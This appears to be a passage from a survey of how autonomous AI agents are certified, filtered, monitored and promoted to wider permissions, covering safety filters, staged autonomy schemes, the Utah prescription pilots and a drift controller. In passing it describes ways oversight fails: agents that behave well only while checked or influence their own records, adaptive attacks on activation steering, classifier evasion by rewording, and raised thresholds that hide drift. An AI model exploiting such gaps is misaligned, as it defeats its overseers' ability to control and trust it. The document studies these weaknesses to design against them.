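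A deployer that widens the scope step by step will calculate a new certificate at each step. Suppose a company does this every month with new logs, and each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is 46%.

The company can avoid this by giving later certificates a smaller share of the allowed error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives the nth check an error of

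δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These shares add up to δ, however many checks there are. With δ = 5%, the first certificate gets about 3% and the twelfth about 0.02%. In the cleanup example, the twelfth certificate would need about 61% more observations to reach the same radius as a single certificate with the full 5%.

The company would still have to fix its quotas before seeing the data. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that teams tend to watch a dashboard and release the agent when the number looks good. Choosing when to stop this way invalidates a certificate designed for a fixed sample. The paper instead uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is more reliable than some minimum. If it isn't, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. A team can therefore check after every task and issue a certificate as soon as the wealth reaches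 that level.

Such a certificate doesn't lapse when performance gets worse. In a test of the software behind *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, it stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. A deployer also needs a way to notice change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes one in which the gambler bets against the claim that nothing has drifted.

For existing logs, Baheri and Wei recommend either a method that stays valid at every sample size or a set of logs held back for certification.

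### Can anyone check the assumptions?

If the facts leave out something that matters, the certificate can be wrong however many logs there are. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. They found no dependence in the 160 state–action pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in four of the seven testable pairs.

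The test can show that a list of facts is inadequate, but not that it is complete. It covers only pairs that appear in the logs, and it misses any dependence on events further back. When Baheri and Wei made it stricter by also considering the previous action, the grid no longer had enough data to test any pair. A deployer who adds a fact after a failed test needs new logs for the certificate, because the guarantee doesn't cover facts chosen from the same data.

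The certificate can allow for small effects of history. If different histories can change the outcome probabilities in the same state by a total of at most η, the limit for T actions rises by at most Tη/2. For example, if history can raise the chance of one outcome by one percentage point and lower another by the same amount, η is 0.02, and the limit for ten actions rises by up to ten percentage points. But someone has to choose η, and no one can prove from the logs that it is large enough.

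The list of possible outcomes needs even more care. The guarantee breaks if the list omits an outcome that does happen, while including one that never happens only makes the shield more cautious. For example, someone who didn't know that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data might have listed "live data lost" as an outcome of deleting the volume, but not "backups lost". They could not have found the mistake in the logs unless someone had already made a call that deleted such a volume.

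The environment may also respond differently to different agents. A file system handles a command the same way whichever model sends it, but a manager may approve a request more readily if it comes from a persuasive model. Approval rates estimated from a less persuasive agent's logs would then be too low for a more persuasive one. The deployer could allow for this by assuming that any request might be approved, whatever the logs show.

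The shield must also determine the facts correctly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that must keep its daily transfers below a cap and must not email personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can add up transfers exactly, but a fallible classifier has to detect personal data in an email. Ray shows that one can set the classifier's threshold to limit how often it misses violations on average, if future violations resemble the test cases. Sometimes the only threshold that meets the limit blocks everything. An attacker can also make the threshold too lenient by rewording the email.

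Ray proves that a filter limited to allowing or blocking actions can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without interfering with agents that obey it. Once the payment has gone through, the filter can't make the agent confirm it, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm. A rule that the system must eventually recover has the same problem. A shield can keep an agent where recovery is possible, but someone else has to carry out the recovery.

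### When refusing to act is dangerous

Halting is harmless for an agent editing files in a sandbox, but not for one steering a car. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most safeguards for language models have this problem, because they refuse when they detect danger and have no way to recover from it. The paper's system, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

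ReGuard learns a safety value and a recovery policy from a text description of the situation. The safety value is the worst-margin estimate from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and the recovery policy chooses the action with the highest safety value. ReGuard allows an agent's proposed action if the value stays positive and otherwise uses the recovery policy. Because ReGuard can replace any action before it takes effect, its learning target is the viability kernel rather than the guaranteed kernel.

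Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model. In simulated driving, the model received the car's position and its distances from obstacles as text, then chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The recovery policy alone reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version that received the exact state instead of text succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%.

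ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy would have failed. It therefore let the car into states that it had misclassified as viable, an error that a coarse grid can also produce when it rounds towards viability. The discount factor used in training may partly explain this, since discounting can make distant failures look avoidable.

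Pandya and colleagues also tested a safeguard that predicted whether the next action would cause a crash and stopped if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped, whereas a moving car can't stop instantly. When they gave it a recovery policy instead, the car still crashed often, because a monitor that looks only one step ahead detects the danger too late.

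Doing nothing can also be harmful in an online shop. In another test, each shopping cart started over its $50 budget, and the agent could remove at most five items before an automatic checkout. ReGuard brought seven of the eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, while three smaller models managed four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank systems that perform similarly.

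In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. It received the correct steering action and had to put it into words. When it gave advice only in danger, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's role in this test resembles that of an overseer who can warn people but can't make them act.

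ReGuard has no certificate. Its safe set is a neural network's estimate, and its failure rates come from simulations similar to those used in training. It also needs a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred, and each version enforces one fixed definition of safety. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, try to remove this last restriction for robots by letting users state the constraint in words. Their filter reduced violations, but its ability carried over only partly to constraints absent from its training.

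### Barriers around what a model writes

Other researchers apply the same mathematics to text generation, treating the model's internal activations as the state and offensive or harmful text as the failure. This is a different problem from keeping an agent's environment recoverable, since a command can delete a database without containing any offensive language.

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained a network to predict from these activations whether a response will become offensive. Their more cautious version gave an average of seven to ten tokens' warning (a token is a word or part of one). On the model Llama 2 7B, it caught 98.5% of offensive responses but also flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. They then nudged the activations towards safer values. Depending on the model, this led to acceptable text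 for 54% to 85% of the prompts that had previously produced offensive text.

Karnik and Bansal offer no certificate. They used the same offensive-language classifier to define failure in training and to score the final results, so these figures don't show how people would rate the text. Their method also represents the state by only the latest token's activations, although the model's next word depends on everything before it. The state may therefore leave out something that matters, as with the four facts in the file system.

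*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that learns barrier functions on a model's activations. If the activations are about to cross a learned boundary, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem guarantees that the activations stay on the right side of the learned boundary, or move back towards it. It covers one small step at a time and assumes that the activations follow a simple approximation during that step. Tran and colleagues state that this gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text, because the learned boundary may not match what people consider harmful.

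On Gemma 2 9B, BarrierSteer cut the success rate of nine standard kinds of attack from 19.5% to zero, but it had been trained on all nine kinds. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% without it. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell further on other models, from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral 8B and from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2 7B.

On Qwen2 1.5B, making the steering ten times stronger cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 12.7%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 60%.

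Keeping activations inside a boundary also leaves no room for error if they can move right along it. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a function that grows without limit as the text's toxicity score approaches a value below the threshold. They prove that the score never passes that value if the text starts far enough below it. If the method must use a smooth substitute that differs from the real toxicity score by at most η, the guaranteed margin shrinks by η.

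Singh and colleagues' proof applies to an idealised model in which text changes continuously and a controller can adjust the first token without limit. This model leaves out the random choice of words and the separate layers of a real language model. They therefore claim the guarantee only for the idealised model and its toxicity score, not for any deployed system.

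## How do schemes for staged autonomy decide on promotion?

Baheri and Wei's shield can permit more actions as the logs provide more information about the tools. Most schemes for everyday use instead make *staged grants*, which widen an agent's permitted scope in steps and attach a condition to each step, usually that the agent has performed well so far.

### A low and falling correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time. At first, the agent only watches a professional at work. It then drafts outputs in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews all of them. In the third stage, a person must approve each output before it has any outside effect. In the fourth, the agent uses the skill alone and people step in only for exceptions.

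Let W be a window of consecutive outputs, and let c(x) be 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 otherwise. The correction rate is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x),

where |W| is the number of outputs in the window. An agent needs only a person's authorization to start drafting. Each later promotion has these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a set limit.
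- If the team has a reliable program for scoring quality, a set share of the outputs reaches a minimum score.
- A person authorizes the promotion.

The system automatically withdraws a skill if the correction rate rises above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. The agent then has to qualify again.

Suppose each window has 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. An agent that needed ten corrections three windows ago and needs two now qualifies, because its rate has fallen from 20% to 4%. An agent that needed no corrections in either window doesn't qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. If an agent's true rate stays at 4%, its latest window will still, by chance, have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 40% of the time.

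Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness. A low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the correction rate is 5%. If the reviewer then gets bored and catches only a fifth, the rate drops to 2% even though the agent is no better than before.

They recommend occasionally planting mistakes to test the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 4 of 20 planted mistakes, the team can divide the 2% correction rate by 4/20 to get the true error rate of 10%. This works only if the planted mistakes are as easy to notice as the real ones.

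In a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, a language model scored the agent's responses. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the agent had guidance drawn from a professional's way of working. The pilot measured response quality, so it doesn't show whether the rule promotes the right skills.

### Slow promotion, fast demotion

Other schemes use more levels and different evidence. *HAIF* (2026) is a framework for teams of people and AI systems, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) covers long-term personal agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair large computer networks, and *Soei* (2026) covers coding agents.

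| Scheme | Evidence for promotion | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | At least 3, 5 and 8 work cycles at successive levels, few errors and none critical, enough capacity to check the work | A critical error, two cycles with too many errors, or too little checking capacity |
| *Incentive-Responsive Agents* | Verified performance over several review cycles | A verified incident or a sustained fall in reputation |
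| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* | A high success rate and quick repairs over a minimum period | Repeated human overrides, after a review |
| *Soei* | Different evidence at each level, such as a log that others can replay before unattended deployment | Worse results, for example after a model upgrade |

HAIF deliberately makes promotion slow and demotion easy. Any team member can demote an agent without formal approval. HAIF also calls for demotion when the team can no longer check an agent's work, which fits Romanchuk and Bondar's advice to let scope grow no faster than the capacity to review it.

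Fast demotion limits how long a bad agent keeps its permissions, but it usually follows an error. That is soon enough if someone can repair the error. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have lost its permissions after the database and its backups were gone. The networking scheme measures success rate and speed but not reversibility, so a quick repair that nobody could reverse scores as well as one that an engineer could undo in a minute.

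### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given p makes this chance less than 5%, a clean record rules out that p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in the next 10,000 trials |
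|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 500 trials raises the limit from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action and widening authority one class at a time. It points out that 9 approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to nearly 100% for the smaller sample and from 82% to 95% for the larger one. It also mentions a practitioner's proposal to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, though no measurements support that threshold.

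Some actions are too rare for an agent's record to justify promotion. Showing that an action fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. An agent that performs the action twice a month would need more than 12 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore requires a team to work out in advance whether the agent's record could be long enough.

The record also has to include proposals that people rejected or abandoned, since counting only completed actions makes the agent look better than it is. If people approve more of an agent's work unchanged but later roll back more of it, the reviewers may be missing mistakes, and the agent shouldn't be promoted.

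The 3/n limit assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. A record applies to one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software, so it may no longer apply if any of them changes. Promotion also changes the conditions. If an agent has drafted 500 good emails but sent none, its record contains no trials of what it will do when it can send them. An agent that behaves well only while someone is checking would also have a clean record.

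Even if conditions stay the same, the limit covers only how often failures happen, not whether they can be reversed. A 0.6% failure rate may be acceptable for editing files with saved versions but intolerable for deleting databases. Separate records also miss dangerous combinations of actions, such as editing data and rotating backups.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

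If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a bad prescription before a physician looked at it. After 500 sound prescriptions, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. From then on, the weekly sample can show that the system is getting worse, but unless the sample is large, it will miss most patients who receive a bad prescription.

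*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system can prescribe only topical treatments. This limit probably does more than the patient numbers to keep mistakes recoverable, because a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it.

The pilot also has limits that a good record can't change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. All the parties must sign a written amendment to change the proposal. After five hundred good prescriptions, the system therefore gets less supervision, but it can't handle additional drugs without an amendment.

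An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot runs in stages, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, reported results from the pilot's first five months, while it was still in its first phase. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a patient would have been harmed, but the 3/n limit applies only to a clean record, so it can't be used here. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Utah has since started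 an independent review.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept promotion by record, but only below a fixed ceiling. When a user authorizes an agent, the grant specifies a set B of effects that the agent may ever be allowed to have. If the system later proposes a set of permissions, the agent receives only those that are also in B:

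active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B.

The system can always narrow the active permissions, but it needs evidence to widen them, and only the user can change B, by issuing a new grant. For example, B might include editing files, running tests and pushing code to a shared branch, but not deploying it. A thousand successful runs could then earn the agent permission to push code, but never to deploy it.

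Zhang and Zhang treat an agent's record as a guide to which permissions below the ceiling should be active, mainly because the evidence often comes from the agent that stands to gain. An agent can influence its own test results, error rates and work history. Even honest evidence of skill doesn't show that an agent will resist hidden instructions in what it reads. A tighter security guarantee would need something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or new approval from a person.

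They prove that every effect stays within a ceiling some user has set, under two main conditions. A monitor that the agent can't alter must check every effect in advance, and no action may do more than the monitor expects. Agents that receive delegated work must stay within the same ceiling.

The grant also lists the changes under which it stays valid. If the agent gets a new model, tool or memory that isn't covered, the monitor suspends the grant, even if every action would still be below the ceiling. A new phase of the task can also count as a change. Moving from testing code to releasing it, for example, makes mistakes more serious even though the agent is the same.

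Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often such a system would interrupt useful work. They acknowledge that the ceiling B is difficult to choose, because a high one guarantees little and a low one hinders useful work. The theorem also limits each effect separately, so a ceiling that includes both editing data and rotating backups still allows the damage they can do together. A deployer can avoid this by applying the growth rule to the ceiling itself.

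Shajari's scheme also has a ceiling, but adds that evidence supports an agent's permissions only while that evidence is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, a trading agent's tests may have assumed normal price swings. In a market crash, those tests no longer justify live trading, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system can then lower the agent's limits, require human approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations. New evidence can restore its permissions.

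This deals with one weakness of track records, because 500 clean trades in a calm market no longer count in a crash. But someone has to specify which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and if nobody lists market volatility, those trades still count.

### Reversibility as a condition

ExxonMobil's scheme has separate five-level scales for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, *Separating Capability from Permission*, 2026). An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could receive. The company then decides how much to allow based on the risk, who is accountable and whether actions are reversible.

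At the third level of autonomy, agents start to act instead of only giving advice. Each action must have human approval, be reversible to the previous step, or come with a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's saved changes as reversible, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

Two deployed systems each run one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this without supervision, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas fields. It is only allowed to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

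Zheng and colleagues suggest that a company could give an agent more autonomy as its systems for reversing mistakes improve, even if the agent itself is no more capable. This is closer to the growth rule than promotion by record is, because the agent's scope depends on what the overseer can restore. But that limit doesn't apply at the fourth level, where agents may take irreversible steps without approval for each one. This level requires stronger justification and safeguards, and the company expects to use it selectively.

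A single level is also too coarse for many of the rules developers already use. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, such as running tests before saving changes to the shared code. Over 40% had more complex conditions, such as allowing internet access only for a particular service. These rules make an agent's scope depend on the state, as the growth rule requires.

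### A controller that only tightens

RiskGate, the controller by Marín and Chaudhary, applies Aubin's regulation map to the limits on an agent's behaviour. Let u be the current list of thresholds, such as how far the agent's tool calls may drift from their usual pattern. Lower thresholds are stricter. The controller may choose only from

R = {u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP}.

The regulation map can only keep the thresholds, lower them or stop the agent. If a false alarm makes a threshold too strict, it stays that way until a human operator loosens it. The operator acts outside the map, so the theory provides no test for when loosening is safe.

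Marín and Chaudhary have good reason not to let the controller loosen its own limits, since doing so would make an unchanged agent look healthier. RiskGate measures the agent's margin as (τ − D)/τ, where D is the measured drift and τ is the threshold. With D = 0.9, raising τ from 1 to 3 increases the margin from 0.1 to 0.7. An attacker who gets a threshold raised therefore also hides the evidence of a problem. Any promotion scheme that measures an agent against its current limits has this weakness, because each promotion makes the next one easier to justify.

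Marín and Chaudhary also prove that RiskGate's viability kernel isn't empty. In the proof, stopped states count as acceptable and the controller can always stop the agent, so the controller can wait until the agent reaches the edge of its limits and then stop it. This argument works for any agent, however dangerous its permissions, as long as stopping is acceptable. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem deliberately weak. To prove that an agent could keep working within its limits, they would need tightening to counteract drift quickly enough, and they leave that proof to later work.

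RiskGate's forecasts can come too late because they rely on an index that combines the margins for three limits,

VI = 0.5d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.2d₃,

where each margin d is at most 1 and becomes negative when the agent breaks that limit. The forecast fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and predicts when it will reach zero. Suppose d₁ is −0.1 and the other two margins are 1. The agent has already broken the first limit, but the index is 0.45. If it is falling by 0.01 per step, the forecast is that 45 steps remain, although the true exit time has already passed.

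Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative because the index can't reach zero before the agent breaks a limit. But a cautious warning would err toward predicting the exit too early. Without a quantitative evaluation, there is no evidence yet of how often RiskGate would warn too late or restrict an agent unnecessarily.

### What the laboratories rely on

Meta's Agents Rule of Two restricts which permissions an agent may combine, regardless of its track record. Anthropic has published broader assessments of the risk from its models. Its August 2026 risk report covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

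Promotion rules also protect a company only if they cover all its agents. According to thezvi's commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same report describes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this kind of risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

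METR (2026) also reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. That argument covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so Anthropic would have to make it again for a more capable model.

If an agent is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safety can disappear, without anyone approving a promotion, when a more capable model takes over with the same permissions. The growth rule doesn't rely on limited capability, because it assumes the agent may take any permitted action, including those the present model would never think of. A company that does rely on it should treat each more capable model as a grant of wider autonomy, even if the permissions stay the same.
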